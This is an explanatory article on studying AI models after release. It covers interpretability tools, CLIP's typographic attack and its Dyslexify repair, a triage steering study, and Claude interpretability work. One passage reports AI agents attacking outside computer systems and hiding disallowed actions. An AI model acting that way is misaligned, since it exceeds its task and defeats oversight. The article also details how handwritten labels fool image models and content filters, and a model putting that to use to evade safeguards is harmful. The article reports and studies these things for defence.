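# Deploying AI systems before their internals are understood, and what later study can recover

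## Why AI systems are released before anyone can explain them

Most AI systems now in general use, including chatbots and image recognisers, are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose result depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. A training procedure, rather than an engineer, sets those numbers by repeatedly correcting them on examples. It can produce a network that translates or writes software without revealing how the network does so. Companies release these networks once tests show that they work well enough. Interpretability, the field that tries to explain what happens inside them, has not kept up. Much of its work is therefore retroactive study, the examination of systems that people already rely on, so it matters a good deal whether such study can still find faults, explain them and get them repaired.

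### A network small enough to read

Take a device with two sensors that ought to agree. Its designers want a network that outputs 1 when the sensors disagree and 0 when they agree, and they have four examples to train it on: both sensors off, both on, and the two cases in which only one is on. Write 0 for off, 1 for on, and *s₁* and *s₂* for the two readings. The following network does the job:

*h₁* = max(0, *s₁* + *s₂*)

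*h₂* = max(0, *s₁* + *s₂* − 1)

output = *h₁* − 2*h₂*

The fixed numbers in these lines, such as the −1 and the −2, are the weights. The values *h₁* and *h₂* are activations, which the network recomputes for each input. The unit that computes each activation is a neuron. With one sensor on, *h₁* is 1 and *h₂* is 0, so the output is 1. With both on, *h₁* is 2 and *h₂* is 1, so the output is 2 − 2 = 0.

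Training finds such weights without anyone working them out or writing down the rule "compare the two sensors". Suppose that late in training the last weight is −1.5 instead of −2. With both sensors on, the output is 0.5 when it should be 0. Changing the weight to −1.6 would lower the output to 0.4, so the training procedure moves the weight in that direction and continues in small steps until the error is gone. A large training run repeatedly makes the same kind of adjustment to billions of weights.

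A different training run might have ended somewhere else:

*k₁* = max(0, *s₁* − *s₂*)

*k₂* = max(0, *s₂* − *s₁*)

output = *k₁* + *k₂*

This network also gets all four examples right. If both sensors give a weak reading of 0.5, they agree, so the answer should be 0. The *k* network outputs 0, but the *h* network outputs 1, a false alarm. No test on the four original examples could have told the two networks apart, but checking their arithmetic reveals the difference in a minute.

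Inspecting these networks is easy only because each has a handful of weights. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) mentions a small transformer, the network design behind today's language models, that learned modular addition (clock arithmetic, where 9 + 5 makes 2). A person might do this with simple carries. The network used a method based on the Fourier transform, which represents numbers as waves, and researchers understood it only in retrospect.

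### Grown, not written

Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, contrasted language models with ordinary software in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. A food delivery app lets a customer tip the driver because a programmer wrote that function, and if tipping goes wrong, someone can look for the lines of code responsible. When a language model summarises a financial document, there are no such lines, and nobody can say precisely why it produces one word and not another. Amodei quoted his co-founder Chris Olah's description of these systems as "grown more than they are built". Alex Mallen of the safety organisation Redwood Research used the same image seventeen months later, when VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Behind the Curtain* that leading laboratories still did not fully understand their own models.

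Developers have to design the training process, but in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms it produces, as Sharkey and colleagues observe. AI systems seem to be released before anyone can explain them mostly because developers can build them without an explanation, and each month of delay loses them customers.

Developers instead test a model by giving it tasks and watching what it does. This is adequate for many faults but weakest for detecting a tendency to deceive. Amodei compared it to asking someone whether they are a terrorist, which may reveal something but hardly enough. Opacity keeps AI out of some uses. Amodei cites mortgage assessment, where the law requires lenders to be able to explain their decisions. Outside such areas, the lack of an explanation has rarely stopped a release.

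### The tools for looking inside

Black-box methods use only a system's inputs and outputs, while white-box methods use its weights or activations. White-box methods have their own vocabulary, most of which the sensor networks can illustrate.

A feature is a direction in a network's activations that corresponds to a recognisable concept. On the four training examples, *h₂* rises above zero only when both sensors are on, so the direction along *h₂* is a feature for "both on". A circuit is a set of components or features that carry out one identifiable computation. In the *h* network, one neuron adds up the readings, the other detects when both sensors are on, and the output subtracts. Amodei describes a circuit in a language model that answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The "Dallas" feature triggers a "Texas" feature, and "Texas" together with "capital" triggers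 "Austin". Transformers also contain attention heads, which are components that move information from some parts of the input to others, for instance from a name to a later pronoun that refers to it.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations to test whether they carry a given piece of information. A probe on the *h* network could learn to tell "both on" from "both off". A probe on the *k* network would fail because *k₁* and *k₂* are 0 in both cases. Sharkey and colleagues caution that even a successful probe detects only a correlation, so the network may not use the information the probe finds.

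To settle that, researchers intervene. Ablation switches a component off. With *h₂* held at 0, the *h* network outputs 2 when both sensors are on and stays right on the other three examples, so *h₂* is needed only in that case. Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations to change behaviour. Adding 0.5 to *h₂* while one sensor is on lowers the output from 1 to 0. Anthropic publicly demonstrated steering with "Golden Gate Claude", a version of its model with a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge turned up. The model brought up the bridge in conversations about other things.

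In a large network, the hard part is finding the features. Anthropic's researchers found some neurons with a clear meaning, but the vast majority responded to a jumble of unrelated words and concepts. They attributed this to superposition, the idea that a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several of them. To separate the concepts, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned list. This method yielded over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model.

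Researchers now dispute whether the second network is necessary. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that the field misread its founding evidence. Much of that evidence came from InceptionV1, an early image model whose last layer had almost no neurons that anyone could easily interpret. Cammarata blames flaws in the model's architecture. With ordinary design improvements and the same size and training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer become easy to interpret. Cammarata extends the claim to language models as a working hypothesis. Shone and Dunlap (2026) provide some support in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, where they used single neurons as tools, without a second network or labelled examples. The neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, but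 they usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. If this holds up, studying a model after its release would take less work, because investigators could start on the model directly. They would still have to find out how the neurons act together.

### Three forms of release

What an investigator can do with these tools, and what anyone can do about a fault, depends on how the system reached its users.

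A hosted service runs on machines that the developer controls, and users send it requests over the internet. The developer can change the model, put filters around it or withdraw it for everyone at once, and users cannot refuse the change or keep the old version. Outsiders normally see only inputs and outputs, so only the developer and those it gives access to can do white-box study, which examines the model's internals.

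An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Its developer can publish a corrected version but cannot recall copies already downloaded, and each holder decides whether to switch. Holders can also alter their copies, and Amodei points out that they can remove the guardrails. But open weights also let anyone with suitable hardware study the model's internals. Shone and Dunlap ran these experiments on open-weight models, even though they did the work at Anthropic, which has its own.

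A model can also reach people as a component of another product, such as a photo search or a hospital's records system. Control is then divided between the model's developer and the product's maker. If the product sends its requests to a hosted model, the developer can change the model, and the product may start to behave differently even though its maker changed nothing. If the product contains a copy of the weights, its maker has to learn of any fault in the model, obtain or train a replacement, and ship an update. People whose photographs or medical records pass through the model usually can't tell which model it is, and the original developer may not know where the copies are.

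### The race and the 2027 goal

Amodei's April 2025 essay described a race between interpretability and model intelligence. Developers who cannot see a model's mechanisms cannot predict which harmful behaviours it might show, and so struggle to rule them out. They also find it hard to get firm evidence that the danger is real, so the debate relies on theoretical arguments that some people find compelling and others laughable. Amodei hoped for an "MRI for AI", a scan with a high probability of revealing a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive and weaknesses that let users get round safeguards. Developers would scan a model, train it further to fix the problems, and scan it again.

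He would "bet strongly" on interpretability reaching that point within 5 to 10 years (between 2030 and 2035). But he thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, three years or more before interpretability was ready, and he called it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be totally ignorant of how such systems work. To narrow the gap, he proposed more researchers, a legal duty on companies to disclose their safety practices, and controls on chip exports to China, which might give democratic countries a lead of a year or two that they could use to work on interpretability. Anthropic set a goal that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

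The goal is less ambitious than the MRI, since detecting a problem is easier than diagnosing it, but its deadline is earlier. It is also hard to check, because showing that a method detects most problems requires knowing how many there are, and nobody knows that for a model in real use.

In 2025 Amodei doubted that even companies within democratic countries could slow down for the sake of safety. But in September 2026 he called for them to do so in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), partly because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and could "outrun our ability to understand and control these systems". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, reports that interpretability is one of four areas Amodei wanted the extra time for. Ball objects that the knowledge gained would stay inside the companies and never reach a person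 deciding whether to trust an output. In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of losing control depends both on how well developers can look inside a model and on whether they are willing, or required, to hold it back.

In the September essay, Amodei also argues for letting capability advance first. He wrote that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense because studying the alignment risks of the models of that time was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria, whereas current models offer a wealth of insight. The argument has some merit, since nobody can examine a mechanism that does not exist yet. But it is an argument for building a model before understanding it, and a developer can then study the model for a year without releasing it.

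The closest thing to a progress report on the 2027 goal came on 3 December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that Anthropic's team had long aimed above all to fully understand the mechanisms in neural networks, but that over the past year it had turned towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, when Smith and seven colleagues announced a move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in the post *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

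Lindsey's reasons concern faults that are already occurring. AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions, and someone has to establish why. Investigators have so far learned a lot by reading what models write while they reason. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked an outside company's systems while working on a coding benchmark. According to VandeHei and Allen, investigators learned from the agents' written reasoning that they had recognised the attack was outside their task. Lindsey expects this black-box method to become less effective because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it out. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at reasoning this way than earlier Claude models. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that "alignment auditing is starting to get really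 hard" and called for new techniques, including interpretability. These statements suggest that, in late 2026, researchers need a reliable way to detect such faults and do not yet have one.

### Five questions to ask of a fault

"Understanding a system after release" can mean several different achievements, and a success in one is easily taken for a success in all. Five questions keep them apart:

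1. Did people notice the fault through the system's behaviour or through its internals?
2. Did anyone locate its cause?
3. Did anyone explain the cause?
4. Did anyone repair the fault?
5. Did the repair reach the copies in use?

Suppose the *h* network is running in thousands of devices, and customers complain of alarms when both sensors read 0.5. They have noticed the fault from the network's behaviour. An engineer who traces the alarm to *h₂*, which stays at 0 when it should cancel *h₁*, has located the cause. To explain the fault, the engineer must also know that *h₂* responds only when the readings add up to more than 1, and that the training examples included no weak readings that would have led to different weights. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding by what it enables, such as correct prediction on arbitrary inputs. By that test, the engineer has explained the fault if he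 or she can predict that two readings of 0.8 will produce an output of 0.4.

The engineer could repair the network without learning what had been wrong, by adding weak readings to the examples and training it again. The engineer could also stop the alarms by filtering out weak readings before they reach the network, but the fault would remain. A filter and a repair can be hard to tell apart from outside. Shone and Dunlap tested methods meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge and found that most appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

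The maker can correct all the devices with one change if they consult a hosted network. But if each device contains its own weights, the maker has to update each one, and devices whose owners never install the update will keep giving the false alarm.

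## CLIP, an image model whose flaw was found in its neurons after release

CLIP is a neural network that scores how well an image matches a piece of text. OpenAI announced it in January 2021 as a general-purpose vision system. About two months later, the company reported a weakness that its researchers had connected to individual neurons. Other researchers have since found the components that cause the weakness and built a repair. The repair works well in CLIP but hardly helps in larger systems that contain an image network of this kind. Researchers disagree about how often knowledge of a model's internals leads to a fix.

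### How CLIP matches pictures to words

CLIP consists of two networks. The image encoder turns a picture into a long list of numbers, and the text encoder turns a sentence into a list of the same length. OpenAI trained them together on images and their captions from the internet, adjusting the weights so that each image's list moved closer to its own caption's list and further from those of other captions. Closeness is measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

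A user can then sort pictures into categories that nobody chose during training. To tell whether a photo shows a clock or a taxi, the user encodes the photo and the phrases "a photo of a clock" and "a photo of a taxi", then picks the phrase whose encoding is closer to the photo's. Photo search compares one sentence with many pictures instead. Developers have used CLIP in so many places because of this flexibility.

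The training also taught CLIP to recognise written words. A photo of a shopfront often comes with a caption that repeats the sign, so a network that responds to the sign will probably match more captions correctly. The training did not separate this ability from the ability to recognise objects.

### Neurons that respond to a thing and to its name

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Goh, Olah and colleagues examined what individual neurons in CLIP respond to. According to OpenAI's summary, they ran a set of images through the network and collected those that activated a neuron most strongly. They also generated images by adjusting the pixels step by step to maximize the neuron's activation. Most neurons in RN50x4, a version of CLIP, were easy to interpret.

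One neuron in CLIP responded to a picture of a spider, the written word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. Another responded to piggy banks and the string "$$$". The researchers called such neurons multimodal, after cells in the human brain that respond to both photographs of a person and that person's written name.

The piggy-bank neuron suggests a way to attack CLIP. If a neuron activates strongly for both a thing and its written symbol, anyone who can write the symbol can activate it, and the later parts of the network cannot use that neuron to distinguish the symbol from the thing. The researchers used written symbols to make CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank. They named the method a typographic attack and found that photographs of handwritten labels often worked too, so an attacker needs only a pen and paper.

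According to the credits in Goh and colleagues' paper, Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, first observed that it was learning to read. After the team found that CLIP was using text to classify images, Radford proposed the attacks and Chelsea Voss confirmed them by experiment. Studying the neurons gave the researchers a reason to try the attacks and an idea of which words would work, though someone could have found the same weakness without examining the neurons, by sticking notes on household objects.

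OpenAI also found other faults by studying CLIP's neurons. It reported a "Middle East" neuron associated with terrorism, and a neuron that responded both to dark-skinned people and to gorillas. It expected such associations to remain in CLIP whether or not users trained it further. But the researchers never found a San Francisco neuron, even though CLIP could often identify photos taken in the city and sometimes even the neighbourhood. They suspected that the information lay in a direction across many neurons or in some more complex form, which a neuron-by-neuron search would not reveal.

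### How large the effect is, and what OpenAI released next

Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025), in *SCAM*, give the probabilities for one attack. Shown a photo of a clock beside a sticky note with the word "taxi" on it, a model of CLIP's type gave "taxi" 87.6% and "clock" 12.4%. (The two add up to 100% because the model had only those labels to choose from.)

The photo belongs to a set of 1,162 that nine people took with their phones, each showing an object next to a handwritten note. For comparison, the researchers made a clean copy of each photo by painting over the writing in the colour of the note. Across 99 models that match images to text, the writing lowered accuracy by about 26 percentage points on average. OpenAI's CLIP models did much worse than average, and the accuracy of one of them, RN50x4, fell from 98% to 33%.

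In March 2021, OpenAI released the weights of RN50x4 and another version, RN101, together with the findings about neurons, so that others could study them. It had not yet decided "if and how" it would release the large versions, but it later did, and by 2023 developers were building one of them, ViT-L-14-336, into other systems. On the photos with notes, ViT-L-14-336 scores 34%, about the same as RN50x4. OpenAI therefore knew about the weakness before it released this version, and the version still had it, though there may have been no good repair at the time.

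### How the weakness spread to other systems

LLaVA is a family of open-weight assistants that answer questions about pictures. Its developers made the output of an existing image encoder part of the input to an existing language model. In all the LLaVA models that Westerhoff and colleagues tested, the encoder is OpenAI's ViT-L-14-336. Two of the smaller models, with 7 and 13 billion weights, drop from about 98% to 58% when the notes appear.

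Image generators also use such encoders. Kandinsky, for example, contains ViT-bigG-14, a model of CLIP's design trained on an open dataset. That encoder's accuracy falls from 99% to 71%. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) list medicine, satellite imagery and content moderation among the other uses of CLIP models. They tested WhyLesionCLIP, a model for classifying skin lesions, and found that written labels lowered its accuracy at detecting melanoma by up to 22%.

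The weakness can apparently spread through training data too. Developers sometimes use CLIP to filter web images, keeping those that match their captions well. Westerhoff and colleagues compared models of the same design trained on different selections from one pool of images. The model trained on the unfiltered pool got 89% of the photos with notes right, compared with 71% for the model trained on images selected by an OpenAI CLIP model. A plausible reason is that CLIP gives high scores to pictures with their captions written in them, so the filter keeps more of the examples that teach a network to rely on text.

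### Dyslexify: finding the heads and switching them off

Hufe and colleagues tried to repair the weakness without retraining the model. They worked on five models from OpenCLIP, a public project that trains models of CLIP's design, and not on OpenAI's own weights.

These models are transformers that cut a picture into square patches and process them together with one extra item, the class token, which collects information from the patches layer by layer. Classification uses only the class token's final value. A word written in the picture can therefore change the answer only if attention heads move information about the word from the patches to the class token.

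To find out where this happens, the researchers pasted a wrong category name onto each picture in ImageNet-100, a collection of photographs in 100 categories. At every layer they trained two probes on the class token, one to predict the object and one to predict the pasted word. The object probe improved gradually across the layers. The word probe did badly in the early layers, then improved abruptly in the second half of the network and ended above 99% accuracy. The attention layers added this information, while the layers between them tended to lose some of it.

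The researchers then gave each attention head a score for how much it concentrates on text. They pasted words at the bottom of 10,000 photographs that had contained little writing, so they knew which patches held the words. The typographic attention score of a head is

*T* = Σₓ [ Σₜ 1(*t*) *A*ₜ(*x*) / Σₜ *A*ₜ(*x*) ]

Here *x* runs over the pictures and *t* over the patches of a picture. *A*ₜ(*x*) is the head's attention from the class token to patch *t*, and 1(*t*) is 1 if the patch contains text and 0 if it does not. Each picture contributes the share of the head's attention to patches that goes to text. If a head puts 0.6 of its attention on the class token itself, 0.1 on a patch showing an object and 0.3 on a patch showing a word, the picture contributes 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75. In the smallest model, a few heads scored far above the rest, all of them in the second half of the network. The word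 probe's accuracy began to rise steeply only after the layers that contained these heads.

A high score shows only where a head attends, and switching the head off might damage something else. The researchers therefore chose the heads by trial. They ranked all heads by score and went down the list, removing one at a time and measuring accuracy on pictures with pasted words and on clean ones. If removing a head did not improve accuracy on the pictures with pasted words, they put it back. They stopped when the next removal would have lowered accuracy on clean pictures to at least one percentage point below the original model's, or after ten heads in a row had brought no improvement.

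For example, suppose a model gets 50% of the pictures with pasted words right and 83% of the clean ones. Removing the top head gives 54% and 82.9%, so the head stays out. Removing the next one changes neither score, so it goes back in. Removing the one after that gives 57% and 81.9%. The score on clean pictures would then be 1.1 points below the original, so the search ends with one head removed.

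The removal itself is simple because a transformer adds up the contributions of its heads:

new class token = old class token + *H*₁ + *H*₂ + … + *H*ₙ

For each chosen head, the researchers set *H* to zero in this sum without changing the patches or any weights. The final selection included at most 10.1% of any model's heads.

### What the repair achieved

ViT-G improved the most on ImageNet-100 with pasted words, rising 22.06 percentage points from 46.70% to 68.76%. Its accuracy on clean pictures fell by 0.66 points, and no model lost a full point. The original ViT-G gets 83% of the clean pictures right, so the pasted words had lowered its accuracy by about 37 points, and the repair recovered roughly three fifths of that loss. On photographs of real written labels, which were not used to choose the heads, the five models gained between 9 and 31 points. The side effects were a little larger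 on other kinds of picture, and one model lost 1.74 points at telling aircraft apart.

Hufe and colleagues also tested whether the heads cause the errors. They kept the heads in place but set each chosen head's attention to the class token to a fixed value α, and rescaled its attention to the patches so that the total stayed at 1. In the head from the earlier example, α = 0.4 changes the attention to the object from 0.1 to 0.15 and the attention to the word from 0.3 to 0.45. With α = 1, the head takes nothing from the patches. Raising α weakened the attacks, and lowering it strengthened them.

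In one of the researchers' pictures, a firearm carries the label "banana". The original model gave "banana" a probability of 96.8% and "firearm" 3.2%. After the researchers turned the heads away from the patches, the model gave "firearm" 75.4% and "banana" 24.6%. Without this change, a person could get a picture of a gun past a content filter by adding a handwritten note. Since "banana" still gets 24.6%, some of the word's influence probably reaches the class token by another route.

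The researchers looked most closely at the head with the highest score in the smallest model. It paid more attention to patches when a picture contained text and more to the class token when it didn't. Some supposedly clean pictures also activated the head, and these turned out to contain watermarks or copyright notices. This supports the explanation, because the researchers had not added that text themselves.

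The repair weakens the model's ability to recognize text, but this hardly shows in its accuracy on clean pictures because few of them require reading. Hufe and colleagues recommend their models only where manipulation is a greater danger than the loss of text recognition. WhyLesionCLIP, which classifies skin lesions, has little need to read. With the repair, it regained up to 19.3% in accuracy under attack and also improved on clean pictures in three of four datasets. The repair would be less suitable for a tool that searches street scenes, where reading text matters more.

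Dyslexify also did not clearly outperform ordinary training. An earlier method, Defense-Prefix, leaves CLIP's image encoder unchanged and learns an extra word to put before each category name. The researchers compared the two methods on only one model. Dyslexify did better on two sets of photographs with real labels, but on a third set Defense-Prefix gained 32 points and Dyslexify gained 10. The researchers also did not design attacks specifically to evade Dyslexify, which is the usual test of a defence. They argue that this is not feasible because an attacker cannot use calculus to optimise a written word, but an attacker could still try many words, sizes and positions and keep whatever works.

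### Faster searches for the same heads

A group at the University of Virginia improved on this in two papers. In July 2026, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, replaced the trial-and-error search with a calculation. Dyslexify's score measures where a head attends but not what it takes from there. The July method picks random directions in the head's output and calculates how much each patch pushes the output along them:

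influence of a patch = *A* × (*V* − *F*)

*A* is the head's attention to the patch, *V* is how far the patch's content points in the chosen direction, and *F* is the average of *V* over all patches, weighted by attention. A patch has a large influence if the head attends to it and its content differs from the rest. If text patches have most of the influence across many random directions, the head probably carries text. The search needs 1,280 pictures and less than a minute on one processor. Suppressing the heads it found raised accuracy by up to 36.1 points. When both methods used the same small set of pictures, this method beat Dyslexify by an average of 6.1 points.

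In November, the same group trained a relative of the sparse autoencoder with a separate part for each head. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, then looked at which pictures activate each feature. Pictures that activate a feature for Siamese cats resemble one another, while those that activate a feature for a written word have only the word in common. Low similarity among a feature's pictures therefore indicates a text head, without any labeling. Gains reached 46.9 points.

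The November paper also includes an adaptive version of the repair that reduces the side effects. It suppresses a text head only when the head's output is unusually large compared with its output on pictures without text. In the largest model, suppressing the heads permanently lowered accuracy on clean pictures by 2.9 points, while the adaptive version lowered it by 0.4. The adaptive version gives less protection, however. With heads chosen by similarity, average accuracy on one set of real labels was 76.8% with the adaptive version, 82.4% with permanent suppression, and 45.6% with no repair.

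### Why the repair does not carry over to assistants

These results are for CLIP-type models used on their own. Hufe and colleagues warned that assistants such as LLaVA might benefit less, because they use the image patches as well as the class token. Blocking the route to the class token leaves information about a written word in the word's own patch.

In their July paper, Liu and colleagues tried a repair inside seven recent assistants from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Gemma3 families. They switched off the text heads for every patch and tested the assistants on questions about pictures that contained misleading words. The average gain per assistant ranged from 0.01 to 1.73 percentage points. Qwen3-VL-8B, for example, went from 70.11% to 71.69%. The paper's abstract describes the gains as substantial, but these figures seem too small to support that. Some of the remaining errors may have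 had nothing to do with the misleading words, so even a perfect repair might not have brought the assistants close to 100%. Still, the gains were far smaller than the 36 points that the same search achieved in CLIP alone.

Replacing the whole encoder did not clearly help either. Westerhoff and colleagues trained a version of LLaVA with a different encoder, keeping the language model, training data and procedure the same. On its own, the new encoder gets 75% of the photos with notes right, compared with 34% for OpenAI's. Inside LLaVA, it did not clearly improve robustness, and the assistant became worse overall. They call the experiment preliminary and cite other researchers who made LLaVA more robust with an encoder trained specifically to resist attacks. A better encoder can therefore help, but its score on its own is a poor predictor of how the assistant will behave.

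The language model seems to matter a lot. The LLaVA models with 7 and 13 billion weights score 58% on the photos with notes, but the one with 34 billion scores 85%, although all three contain OpenAI's vulnerable encoder. GPT-4o, a commercial model from 2024, lost only 3 points. A capable language model may be able to infer from the rest of the encoder's output that the word is on a note and the object is something else. Adding "Do not get fooled by typographic attacks" to the question made little difference.

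For a classifier, the position is fairly good. Hufe and colleagues have published repaired models that a product's maker can swap in, though nothing obliges anyone to do so, and copies already in use stay as they are. Makers of assistants have so far gained more from better language models than from any knowledge of CLIP's heads. (Such dependence on a shared component is also one way in which an early design can become hard to replace.)

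### A test in which the answer seemed to be inside the model

*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, March 2026) is much more pessimistic about repairs based on a model's internals. It tested whether such methods could correct language models that fail to recognise emergencies in medical triage.

The study used 400 short case descriptions. A physician wrote 200 of them, and the other 200 were anonymised messages from patients in Medicaid, the US health programme for people with low incomes. Three physicians judged each case independently and settled their disagreements by consensus. They found hazards, such as a dangerous drug interaction, in 144 cases and judged the other 256 harmless. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open-weight model, detected 65 of the hazards and missed 79. Steerling-8B, which its developers had designed to be interpretable, detected 51. It has a layer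 of 33,732 named medical concepts that a user can turn up or down.

The researchers then trained probes on Qwen's activations to separate hazards from harmless cases. The best probe had a 0.982 probability of ranking a randomly chosen hazard above a randomly chosen harmless case, where guessing would give 0.5. Apparently the activations contained nearly all the information needed for the right answer, but the model's replies still missed more than half of the hazards.

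To close this gap, they tried four methods. In Steerling, they changed the concepts linked to the type of hazard. In Qwen, they trained a sparse autoencoder, found 3,695 features associated with hazards, and fixed the top 20 at the levels typical of detected hazards. The other two methods look nearly the same. Both steered Qwen while it wrote its reply, using the average difference between its activations on detected and on missed hazards. They call the first, at layer 22, activation patching, and say the second, at layer 23, uses a truthfulness separator vector.

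| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling: hazard concepts switched off | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling: hazard concepts set to high natural levels | 19 of 85 | 24 of 47 |
| Steerling: random concepts switched off | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen: sparse autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen: activation patching, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
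| Qwen: activation patching, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen: separator vector, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen: separator vector, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

The Steerling figures cover only the cases the physician wrote. In those cases, changing random concepts worked about as well as changing the relevant ones, so the corrections probably came from disturbing the model in general. Changing the autoencoder features in Qwen had no effect. The separator vector did best, with a net gain of 15 detections, but it left 60 of the 79 errors uncorrected. All these counts cover only hazards, so they would not show whether an intervention also made the model flag harmless cases.

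Basu and colleagues offer several explanations. Nearly all of Steerling's concept activations were close to zero, so the model was probably computing its answers without using the concepts. In Qwen, later layers may have compensated for a change at a single layer. The difference between a detected and a missed hazard may also not lie along any single direction.

The study has weaknesses that make its result less general than its title suggests. A program counted a reply as a detection if the reply contained certain keywords, so it could miss advice such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". With a better program, Qwen's detection rate rises from 45% to 73%, so about half of the 79 errors may not have been errors. The researchers point out that the program treated replies with and without an intervention alike. But they also used its classifications to calculate the steering direction,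 and a direction calculated from two badly sorted groups is likely to be poor.

The probe's score also calls for some caution. The physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazards, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases were real messages from patients. A probe that had learned only to tell a physician's prose from a patient's would score about 0.83. The sparse autoencoder was also a weak example of its kind. The researchers trained it only on the text of these 400 cases, and it used an average of 1,455 features for each word or part of a word, although the method is meant to use only a few.

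### The dispute over whether internal findings permit repair

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, take a more hopeful view, though they do not discuss the triage study. They call a finding actionable if it informs a decision that nobody would otherwise have made and that serves a purpose beyond interpretability. They accept much of the criticism, including that researchers often work on simplified problems, compare their methods only with one another, and can publish without showing any practical use. In one benchmark they cite, prompting a language model or training it further often steered it better than interpretability methods did.

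Orgad's group argues that the field mainly lacks the right tests. It says researchers should compare a proposed repair with ordinary methods such as prompting and further training. Changing the component thought to cause a behaviour should change that behaviour as predicted and leave others alone, and the finding should hold in other models and settings. The group considers targeted repairs among the most useful things interpretability could offer, because retraining is expensive and can introduce new faults, but concedes that they are "not yet fully practical".

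Dyslexify does quite well by these standards in a classifier, but less well in an assistant. Most of the triage interventions do badly. The separator vector did beat a random direction at strength 5, but Basu and colleagues ran out of computing time before they could compare the two at strength 10, where the vector worked best. They also seem to have calculated the vector from the same cases they tested it on, so the gain of 15 detections might be smaller with new patients.

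### Why one repair worked and the other did not

The two studies differ in almost every respect, including the models, the tasks and the quality of the tools, so no single cause is certain. The most important difference is probably the kind of fault. CLIP's class token received information that it should not have had, and the researchers could stop the error by blocking that information. Qwen's activations seemed to contain the right information, but it did not affect the reply. Correcting that fault means getting the model to use the information, and switching off a component will do this only if the component was preventing it.

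CLIP also has a convenient place to intervene, because everything that affects the classification has to pass through one class token, and a small number of heads bring the text there. Qwen writes a reply of up to 300 words or parts of words, computing each from many layers and from everything before it. The results with assistants support this explanation. The assistants have the same kind of fault as CLIP, and the method of finding heads is much the same, but the word can reach the language model through many patches, and the gain almost disappears.

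The method of choosing components also mattered. Hufe and colleagues kept a head on their list only if removing it improved the answers. Basu and colleagues picked features that were statistically associated with hazards, but such features may have no influence on the reply. Testing influence is much easier for CLIP, because anyone can paste a word onto a picture to get two versions that differ only in that word, while writing a medical case with and without its hazard takes a physician.

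When repair fails, a probe may still be useful as a warning. Basu and colleagues suggest running one alongside the model to flag cases it is likely to get wrong and send them to a person. The model would still make the same mistakes, but fewer of them would reach a patient. Researchers would first need to show that the probe recognises hazards in messages from real patients, since the study included only 12 such messages.

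## How much of a commercial model could be read after release

CLIP and the Qwen model in the triage study are open-weight, so anyone could examine them. Anthropic keeps the weights of its Claude models private, and its own researchers have done most of the published work on Claude's internals. They published two of their largest studies after the models were in use. A third study includes work done before a model's release.

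| Model | Release | Study published | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | March 2024 | May 2024 | Sparse autoencoders |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | November 2024 | March 2025 | Attribution graphs |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | May 2026 | Natural language autoencoders |

These gaps are short, but so is a model's commercial life. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, a month after publishing its study of Claude 3 Sonnet.

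### Claude 3 Sonnet and its millions of features

In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (May 2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on activations from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic calls the method "dictionary learning" in *Unlocking AI understanding*, an information sheet for general readers.

For each token (a word or part of a word), the model computes an activation *x*, which is a long list of numbers. The autoencoder has its own list of features. It gives each feature *i* a strength *fᵢ*, which is zero or positive, and a direction *dᵢ*. It then tries to rebuild the activation from them:

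*x̂* = *b* + Σᵢ *fᵢ* *dᵢ*

Here *b* is a constant. Training adjusts the autoencoder to make this loss small:

loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σᵢ *fᵢ* ‖*dᵢ*‖

The first term is the error of the reconstruction. The second is a charge for using features, and λ sets how high the charge is. (The length ‖*dᵢ*‖ is there because the autoencoder could otherwise avoid the charge by making every strength tiny and every direction long.)

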